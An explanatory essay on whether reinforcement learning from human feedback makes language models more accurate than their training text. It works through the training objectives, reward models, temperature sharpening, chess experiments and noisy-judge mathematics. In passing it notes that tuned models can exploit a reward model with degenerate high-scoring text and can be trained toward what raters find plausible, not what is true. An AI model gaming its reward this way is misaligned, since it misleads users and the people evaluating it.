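# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models better than their training data?

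## Base models, preference training and the claim in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous amount of writing by people of every skill level, which is called pretraining. They then tune it to answer questions and follow instructions, which is called post-training. RLHF is one part of post-training and became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

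Researchers and commentators disagree about whether RLHF makes a model more capable. Some argue that a model that imitates the internet will be about as error-prone as the internet, and that RLHF makes it less so by penalising errors. Others argue that a model gains nearly all of its ability in pretraining, and that RLHF mostly changes the style of its answers. Both views depend on claims about what each stage of training optimises.

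### What a base model learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To write, it picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) reports that models are usually trained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much data as they use.

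Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so that the real text becomes as probable as possible. For a text of T tokens, the loss (the number that training lowers) is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that did in fact come next. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that lowering this loss amounts to lowering the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the training text and the model:

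$$D_{KL}(p_{data} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}\left[\log p_{data}(x) - \log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The term with $p_{data}$ doesn't depend on the model, and the other term is the loss, up to scale, so minimizing the loss minimizes the divergence. The loss is therefore lowest when the model exactly matches the distribution of its training text, including its mistakes.

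Suppose a question appears many times in the corpus, always in similar contexts, and seven answers in ten are right. A model that assigns probability q to the right answer has an expected loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7. A model that puts 99% on the right answer has a loss of 1.39, more than twice as much, because it is heavily penalized for giving so little probability to the wrong answers in the corpus. The ideal predictor therefore gets the question wrong three times in ten when it samples in proportion to its probabilities, as often as the corpus does.

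A language model's probabilities depend on everything earlier in the text, so the same model can produce good text when continuing a medical textbook and bad text when continuing a careless forum thread. Because the pretraining objective reinforces every token equally, Wang and colleagues conclude that a base model (a model with pretraining only) cannot distinguish preferred from dispreferred outputs. That seems too strong a claim about what the model represents internally, since telling good sources from bad ones helps it predict both, although nothing in the loss makes it favour the good ones.

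A base model does not necessarily answer a question. Goldberg (2023), a computer scientist who works on language, notes that it may follow a question with an answer, with further questions, or with a remark about where the question came up. Lambert gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, correctly supplied George W. Bush but then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on that base, also named Bush, gave the dates of both his terms and stopped.

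### From human judgements to a reward

Researchers used RLHF in 2017 to train programs to play Atari games and first applied it to language models in 2019. The recipe that became standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors.

Preference training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The model still learns by imitation, but it now imitates a few dozen people who passed a screening test and were trying to be helpful. This could improve its answers even before any training that penalizes errors.

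Next come the comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to one prompt, typically between four and nine, and a contractor ranks them. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The InstructGPT set covered 33,000 prompts. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a language model that outputs a single score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. The Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952, ties the scores to the choices:

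$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If one answer scores one point higher, the model predicts that it will win 73% of the time, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

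Only the differences between the reward model's scores matter, so no particular score marks an answer as wrong. If two answers are both false, the one that raters dislike less still scores higher. An error that the rater overlooks carries no penalty. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman conceded that raters often lack the information to check a statement and approve of what sounds right.

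Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model writes its own answers to fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, changes the parameters so as to raise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model it started from. In practice the algorithm compares each answer's score with an estimate of the model's usual score. It then makes answers that score above the estimate more probable and those that score below it less probable. When people say that RLHF penalises errors, they mean this reduction in probability, which has no counterpart in pretraining.

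The KL term charges the model for drifting away from its starting point, with β setting the price. Without it, the model can find odd or degenerate text that the reward model happens to score highly. For a given reward, the best possible trade-off has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum multiplies the probability of each answer the model could already give by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a wrong one otherwise, the right answer scores one point higher, and β is 0.5. The odds rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the right answer's share goes to 76%. If raters prefer the wrong answer by the same margin, the share of right answers drops to about 5%. An answer with no probability at the start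 gets none at the end, although real models give almost any text some tiny probability, so this limit is one of degree.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. It solves the last equation for r and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the model trains directly on a fixed set of winning and losing answers. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference training, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human opinion with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a program passes its tests. Lambert credits the name to the Tülu 3 project of 2024 and the method's popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Developers now put a growing share of post-training compute into verifiable rewards,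 and much of the feedback still called "human" comes from other AI models. A recent chatbot's lead over its base model is therefore poor evidence about RLHF in particular.

### The claim

In 2023, some users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argued that the intelligence of a base model's output should be close to the average of what people post online. They reasoned that training sets are too large for anyone to select the text in detail for quality, and that text influences a model in proportion to its quantity, so there are too few great novels to raise that average much.

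*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a post from that year, reaches a similar conclusion from the training objective. A model that learns chess from records of games is rewarded only for predicting the next move, whether the player it follows wins or loses. Similarly, any rationality a language model displays is an imitation of rationality in its training text. The post calls this brittle because the model can switch from emulating a careful reasoner to emulating something else, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced angry replies to a user. On this account, developers add the rational, goal-directed behaviour during the brief tuning at the end.

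A commenter thought this credited the wrong stage. They argued that if rationality means being good at solving problems, pretraining builds most of it and fine-tuning "just adjusts what gets to the output". The commenter granted that a broken machine does nothing useful, but said that maintaining a machine is easier than building one from nothing, so the capability is mainly in the machine. The author accepted the point about definitions but stood by their own point about brittleness.

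Another LessWrong post, *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality*, used test results to dispute the averaging premise. GPT-4 scored far above the median on standardised exams, whereas a model that merely copied people should score at or below it. It also made mistakes typical of people. When asked to pick the larger city in 34 pairs of similarly sized American cities, it was right 53% of the time but stated an average confidence of 73%. When asked to imagine coin tosses, it switched between heads and tails 61% of the time, which is very close to the human rate of 60% and above the 50% expected from a fair coin.

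One reply was that a model predicts whichever writer the context suggests, not the average internet user, and that chat tuning settles it on one persona so users no longer have to specify one. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* adds that a model can predict a person's errors without being as error-prone as that person.) The author answered that the model still has some default when given a minimal prompt, and that this default was plainly better than the median user. That seems right, but the GPT-4 in these tests had already been through RLHF. The results are evidence against the idea that chatbots are average, but they don't show which stage of training is responsible.

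The other half of the claim is that preference training penalizes wrong answers. Goldberg explains this most clearly, saying that demonstrations give a model only positive feedback, whereas a model that produces its own answers can also be told "this is not correct". In the RLHF Book, an online textbook, Lambert likewise stresses that RLHF works on whole responses and marks some of them as ones to avoid, while fine-tuning on examples works token by token. The full claim is that a base model reproduces the mixture of sense and error in its corpus, that preference training makes the errors less likely, and that the tuned model ends up smarter than the average of its training text.

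The opposing view accepts the formulas but doubts that training with them adds much ability. The RLHF Book says that preference training mostly changes style and improves capabilities less, and it treats post-training in general as elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can already do. Its example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides the post-training. A stricter version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that tuning mainly selects a format. Lambert rejects it because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has raised base models' scores on a range of reasoning tests, though that is evidence about verifiable rewards, not human ratings. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison 2024) because it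 scores what raters tend to like, not whether the problem is solved. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gave a related description of AI assistants as characters that a predictive model simulates.

### Better than what, and in what respect

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the tuned model with different things. "The training data" can mean the average of the corpus, which is hard to measure because a corpus can't be tested directly, and which is an average over filtered tokens rather than people. It can also mean the best writers in the corpus. Researchers more often compare the tuned model with its own base model. The result then depends on whether they use the base model's default output, including cases where it responds to a question with more questions, or its best output, obtained by putting worked examples in the prompt, choosing among several samples or lightly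 tuning the model.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the answers to some set of questions in the corpus are right, and that the best writers are right 95% of the time. The base model scores 35% by default and 75% with good elicitation, and the tuned model scores 72%. Preference training has doubled the default score and raised it above the corpus average, but the tuned model is still well below the best writers, and a skilled user could have done as well with the base model. Both sides of the dispute could cite this result as support.

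InstructGPT shows a milder form of the same effect. Contractors preferred the answers of its largest version to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 given a prompt with examples of good behaviour 71% of the time. The prompt closed part of the gap, and supervised fine-tuning may account for some of the rest.

"Less dumb" is just as vague. It could refer to knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness or reliability (how often a model does what it is able to do). The comparisons contain too little information to make large gains in knowledge plausible. A ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits, so 33,000 rankings carry at most about 76 kilobytes, while pretraining uses trillions of tokens of text. Later recipes use around a million comparisons, which is still very little information next to pretraining. A few kilobytes could still be enough to change a habit, and reliability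 is largely a matter of habit. The rise from 30% to 76% in the earlier example is a gain in reliability, because the model could already produce the right answer. Reasoning falls between knowledge and reliability, because raters can penalize a faulty step in a long argument only if they can follow the argument.

Preference training can make a model more truthful while making it worse at other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The plain form of the same tuning lowered scores on the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the process.

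## Whether a model that imitates text can exceed the average of that text

A base model can beat the average of its training text without human feedback, although the case for RLHF usually rests on the assumption that it cannot. The ideal predictor in the earlier example was right only as often as its corpus because it based its predictions only on how often each answer occurred, its prompt held no clue about who was writing, and it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities. If any one of these conditions changes, a base model can do better.

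In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) distinguishes between beating the average person, beating the best single person, and matching whoever is best at each question. Cunningham thinks an imitator can easily beat the best single person by cancelling out noise and combining what different people know. Matching the best person on every question would take more, such as filling gaps that no person has filled.

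### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that human ability does not limit how capable a model that predicts human text can become. One example uses hash functions, which turn a text into a code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Anyone with a computer can publish a list in which each code comes before the text that produced it. A model predicting the list from left to right would have to break the hash function to work out each text from its code. Ordinary text can be hard to predict for similar reasons. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which the researchers may not have been able to foresee. A model that is already as capable as the writers can therefore still lower its training loss by improving.

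*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point using the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded planetary positions in the late 1500s but never found the laws behind them. A model trained to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better if it worked out those laws, so training would favour learning them. The page presents this as possible in principle, but notes that language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

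Most replies to Yudkowsky accepted the principle but disputed what follows from it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, agreed that a predictor would become much smarter than a person in the limit, but thought the difficulty of a perfect score reveals little about a model that is nowhere near one. He compared the task to playing rock paper scissors after seeing an encrypted version of the opponent's move. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games by guessing. Christiano also suggested that much of a model's useful ability may consist of reasoning steps copied from people. One could test this by comparing a model's direct forecast of a news event with the forecast it reaches by predicting how a person would reason about the event.

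Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, stressed that models have limited resources and would waste them by attempting nearly impossible predictions. He divided human errors into systematic and random ones. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to reproduce the process that causes it, while predicting someone's random errors is like predicting lottery numbers.

A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that its title is a claim about what models are, while its argument only describes the task they train on. The reviewer preferred an earlier post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, which rejects that limit without making a claim about what models are. The reviewer added that the question had little practical importance by 2024 because developers no longer relied on prediction alone. It still matters for judging RLHF, because working out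 what human feedback adds requires knowing what prediction achieves by itself.

Yudkowsky's argument is about what a model can work out, which may differ from what it writes. A model that can predict a writer's mistakes will by default reproduce them when it continues that writer's text. To get better text, a user has to change the prompt or the sampling method.

### Prompts that imply a competent author

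An ideal predictor weighs up who might have written the text so far. If a stands for a type of author and x for the text already on the page, its probability for a continuation y is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\, \pi_a(y \mid x)$$

where P(a | x) is the probability that an author of type a wrote x. A real model may approximate this without any explicit list of authors.

Suppose a tenth of the authors in a corpus are competent and answer some kind of question correctly 90% of the time, while the rest manage 30%. The corpus average is 36%. If the prompt has a precise, well-informed style that is 20 times as common among competent authors as among the rest, the odds that its author is competent rise from 1:9 to 20:9, or about 69%, and the model's accuracy rises to about 71%. A clumsy prompt would lower the model's accuracy in the same way.

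The subject of a question also gives the model a clue about whom to imitate, because people tend to write about what they know. Cunningham says a model will therefore answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. This fails where the people who write most about a subject know least about it. Cunningham's examples include conspiracy theories and astrology. In 2023, GPT-4 answered a question about the characteristics of Virgos with a straightforward list of traits.

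It is less clear whether such clues can take a model beyond every author in its data. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every chess game played by humans and none played by computers. titotal argued that it would learn to play human chess and that the chess program Stockfish would beat it easily. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. If game records name the winner before listing the moves, a user can begin the prompt by saying that White wins, and a good enough predictor could then produce superhuman play. titotal answered that this would still be pattern matching on human games.

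Developers already use the milder version of Shlomi's idea. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess model trained on games that each began with an encoding of both players' ratings, so a user can set its strength by choosing a rating. But naming a strong player does not give a model strength it lacks. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model fine-tuned separately on the moves of 14 famous players, ten of them current top players. For 13 of the 14, the tuned model predicted the player's moves better than the original did, by at most 3.2 percentage points. Its playing strength stayed within 40 rating points of the original's.

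### Low temperature as a majority vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, examined the averaging premise mathematically. They imagine k sources of data, which they call experts however weak they are. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. Each training example comes from an expert chosen at random, so a model with unlimited data and perfect training learns the mixture

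$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

A reward r(x, y) measures how good answer y is for question x, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns on the test questions. The model achieves "transcendence" if its average reward exceeds that of its best expert, $\max_i R(f_i)$.

Their Proposition 1 states that a model that samples from the learned mixture never does so. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, which gives

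$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The model scores exactly the average of its experts, so the premise is correct in this setting. But the proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered every question, which rules out the clues about authorship described above. Zhang and colleagues note that a model might beat its best expert if this assumption doesn't hold.

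Sampling at a lower temperature changes the result. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1 nothing changes, and as T approaches zero the model always gives its most probable answer, which is the one with the most support across all the experts. A very low temperature therefore works as a majority vote. By Proposition 2, the model earns more reward than the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if this majority vote does too.

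If a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 40% and ten different wrong answers 6% each, plain sampling is wrong 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the model squares each probability, which gives 0.16 for the correct answer and 0.0036 for each wrong one, or 0.036 for all ten. The correct answer's share rises to 0.16/0.196, or about 82%. At temperature 0.25 it passes 99%. Lowering the temperature helps here because the correct answer is much more likely than any single wrong answer, even though the wrong answers are more likely in total.

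The vote can also combine knowledge that no single expert has in full. In Proposition 4, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random everywhere else. The random guesses spread evenly over the possible answers, so in every area the one expert who knows it makes the correct answer the most probable.

### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three language models, each with 50 million parameters, on human chess games from the website Lichess, which supplied about a billion games from 2023. ChessFormer 1000 trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, and the other two models had cut-offs of 1300 and 1500. The training text gave the moves and the final result as characters, with no player ratings, picture of the board or rules. The researchers rated each model from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, counting a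 game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They outplayed the players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. In a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) report that the project was inspired by Maia 1, an earlier model that was trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500. Zhang and Malach compare the effect to a beginner who always plays the move that most of an audience of players rated 1000 calls out. Individual players blunder often, but they rarely all make the same blunder at once.

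The move-by-move data fit this explanation. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate ChessFormer 1000's chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but by more than five points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top-ranked move rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most moves hardly improved, and the gain came largely from avoiding serious mistakes in a few positions.

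ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes such mistakes. They measured how much players' choices varied in common positions and found less variety at each higher rating cut-off, as this explanation requires. The measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. All three models also ended up rated near 1500, so a limit on what a model of this size can do from the text of the moves alone would produce the same pattern.

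According to Zhang and Malach, a rating of 1500 is about average, so the vote raised weak play to an ordinary level. *CHSM8* reports a match in which its base model beat ChessFormer 1500 by 163 wins to 7, with 30 draws, a difference of about 363 rating points. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results offer no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

They also tested several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Scores again improved at lower temperatures.

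### Specialists and combined knowledge

Majority voting only works if errors are scattered. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this route "skill denoising". They distinguish it from "skill selection", in which a model follows whichever source knows the subject, and "skill generalization", in which it combines facts that no single source has put together.

They tested all of these on invented facts about fictional people and places, which could not have been in the models' pretraining data. They trained a language model on paragraphs in which simulated experts mixed true and false claims. In the denoising experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, with errors drawn separately for each expert. After training on paragraphs from 100 such experts, GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) answered more than 80% of the questions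 correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

Skill selection can work even at temperature 1, where a model samples in proportion to its training text. A lawyer who is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and a doctor with the opposite record, would each score 60% on an even mixture of questions. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model trained on that text is right 84% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3). If each instead writes 90% of the text in the other's field, the model is right only 36% of the time, worse than either expert. Abreu and colleagues prove for two experts that an imitator can beat both only if, on average, the one who knows more about a question also writes more about it.

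The experiment varied how strongly the simulated experts kept to their own subjects. GPT-2 became more accurate the more they did so, and with enough experts it approached perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Each expert's errors were still random, so majority voting may account for part of that result.

Combining facts was much harder. A version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters had to answer questions that required two facts, each known to a different expert. It answered 34% correctly, against 20% for simple guessing based on which names occur together. Varied phrasing in the training text raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, it got more than 60% right, because it then needed only one expert's knowledge at each step. Cunningham gives a possible example from a real model. GPT-3 answered questions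 in Catalan fairly well even though its training data contained only 35 million words of Catalan, so it can presumably state facts in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knows.

### Longer answers

Temperature acts on one token at a time, while an answer may run to hundreds of tokens, so lowering the temperature does not always favor the most probable answer. In the earlier example, the correct answer has a probability of 40% and ten wrong answers have 6% each. If all the wrong answers begin with the same word and the correct answer begins with another, the wrong answers' first word has a probability of 60%. At temperature 0.5 the model chooses that word 69% of the time, and the probability of the correct answer drops from 40% to 31%. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves more generally that token-by-token methods cannot reproduce the sharpening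 of whole answers unless they have information about whole answers.

Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proposes a way to improve a base model's reasoning without training or an outside signal. Their algorithm repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the versions that are more probable overall under the base model. They report that base models sampled this way reason about as well in a single attempt as models after reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. In a less favourable later test, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that the method added 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On the harder AIME competition problems, one base model scored 13.75% with the method and 13.33% by taking the most probable token each time. Models after reinforcement learning stayed roughly 5 to 14 points ahead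 across the comparisons.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained base models to match the sharpened distribution directly. The gains were noisy and specific to certain models and tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from selecting answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, regardless of the method used. Sharpening is therefore a source of improvement, but on hard reasoning problems it achieves less than reinforcement learning can.

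The mathematics of RLHF shows how easily one could mistake sharpening for the effect of human judgement. In the formula for the optimum of reinforcement learning, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{ref}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the reward r contains no human opinion at all and is simply the starting model's own log-probability for the answer, $\log \pi_{ref}$. The optimum is then proportional to

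$$\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* also shows. With β = 1 this squares every probability, and the correct answer in the example again rises from 40% to 82%. A training run that rewarded the model for nothing but its own confidence would have doubled its accuracy. A tuned model that scores above the average of its corpus is therefore not, by itself, evidence that human feedback made it smarter.

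### Errors that many people share

None of this removes a mistake that most writers make. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40%, one popular misconception has 50%, and ten other wrong answers have 1% each. The correct answer's probability falls to 39% at temperature 0.5 and to 29% at 0.25, and near zero the model always repeats the misconception. Lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent, which makes it less accurate when its most probable answer is wrong.

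Kulveit's distinction between random and systematic errors explains the difference. A model can't predict which random error will appear, so it spreads probability thinly over many of them, and a vote removes them. It learns systematic errors because they recur in the text. A prompt that implies an expert can still help if experts avoid the mistake and write enough about the subject. If experts share the mistake, the model needs information from outside its own probabilities, and human ratings can supply it only if the raters are more accurate than the text.

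## What penalising errors can add, in theory

A reward can supply information from outside the training data and so remove a mistake that most writers make. The formula for the optimum of RLHF shows how much training reduces the mistake, and when it makes the mistake more common instead.

### Deriving the optimum

In the formula given earlier, the optimum π* multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divides by Z. To see why nothing does better, take a single prompt and solve that formula for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y) - \beta \log \pi_{ref}(y) + \beta \log Z$. When this replaces r(y) in the RLHF objective J, the terms with $\pi_{ref}$ cancel, which leaves

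$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term β log Z is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus.

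The constant Z drops out when one compares two answers, a and b:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(a)}{\pi_{ref}(b)} \times e^{\,(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

So training multiplies the old odds by a factor that depends only on the gap in reward and on β. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by the strength of new evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In its example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The optimum is then the starting model's distribution of texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Replacing "inoffensive" with "correct" gives the best theoretical case for the claim that RLHF makes models less error-prone. An ideally tuned model would always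 answer the way the starting model answers when it is right.

Korbak and colleagues also explain why the KL term matters even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, however many other good texts there are. Earlier models tuned on reward alone for translation, summarisation and dialogue had produced repetitive and less fluent text.

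Actual training only approximates π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* adds that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty altogether. The derivation also assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt without affecting any other. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit it learns on some questions can spread to others, for better or worse, and the formula doesn't show how far.

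*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that the penalty also keeps an answer of probability zero at zero, because any distribution that gave it some probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the starting model. Very small probabilities are also hard to raise. If the right answer starts at one in a million and β is 0.5, its reward must be 6.9 points higher than the alternatives' to bring it to roughly even odds. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that means raters would prefer it a thousand times for every time they preferred something else. The model would also have to write about a million answers to produce one right answer that training could reinforce.

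### One misconception, three rewards

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, repeats a popular misconception 45% of the time and makes other errors 15% of the time. Let β be 0.5, and let the reward be 1 for an answer the judge approves and 0 for any other. Approval then multiplies an answer's weight by e², or about 7.4.

If the judge approves only the correct answer, that answer's weight rises from 0.40 to 2.96, while the other answers keep a combined weight of 0.60. The correct answer's share is then 2.96/3.56, or about 83%. The table gives the results for other judges, and for lower temperatures without a judge. In the temperature rows, the other errors are ten answers at 1.5% each.

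| | Correct | Misconception | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Reward for the correct answer only | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| Reward for the misconception only | 10% | 86% | 4% |
| Reward for both | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| No reward, temperature 0.5 | 44% | 56% | under 1% |
| No reward, temperature near zero | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Low temperature again favours the misconception, and only a judge who can tell it from the truth can correct this. A judge who approves both answers removes the occasional errors, but the correct answer ends at 46%, compared with 44% from changing the temperature without a judge. Such a judge therefore adds almost nothing to what the base model's probabilities already contained.

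A good judge can also improve answers without reinforcement learning. In a method called best-of-N, one draws several answers from the base model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If each draw has a 40% chance of being correct, at least one of four will be correct 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the time, and a perfect judge will pick it. A judge who prefers the misconception would lower the chance of a correct result to 9%. Reinforcement learning stores the judge's preferences in the model, so the user needs only one draw and no judge.

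### How good the judge has to be

If a share q of raters prefers the correct answer to the misconception, the Bradley–Terry formula sets the reward gap at log(q/(1 − q)). At the optimum, the odds of the correct answer against the misconception change by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.5, this squares the raters' odds. If 60% of them choose correctly, the factor is 1.5² = 2.25, and the odds in the example go from 40:45 to 2:1 in favour of the truth. If only 40% choose correctly, the odds fall to about 2:5. Preference training can therefore turn a slight majority among raters into a large majority of the model's answers, whether or not those raters are right. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed with researchers 77% and 63% of the time, which would be good enough if their mistakes were random.

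Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the random case for reinforcement learning with automatic checks. They describe a checker by the difference

$$J = \Pr(\text{approves} \mid \text{correct}) - \Pr(\text{approves} \mid \text{wrong})$$

(this J has nothing to do with the objective above). Their model of training draws a group of answers to a prompt, compares each reward with the group's average and reinforces the answers above it. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ(p) the spread of the rewards, then p changes at the rate

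$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as p lies strictly between zero and one. Errors therefore die out whenever J is above zero, and noise in the checker only slows this down. They take over whenever J is below zero. If p starts at exactly one, it doesn't change, which is the problem of probability zero again. To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python programming tasks and deliberately corrupted the rewards. Its accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

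This result for imperfect judges holds only if the equation has no KL penalty. A checker that approves 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones has a J of 0.2. Without a penalty, enough training would remove every error. With β at 0.5, the average reward gap of 0.2 raises the weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones by a factor of only e^0.4, or about 1.5, so accuracy rises from 40% to about 50% and stops there. Human errors are also less random than artificial noise. A rater who believes a misconception will approve it every time, so a judge whose J is positive overall can have a negative J on the questions where the training text was also misleading.

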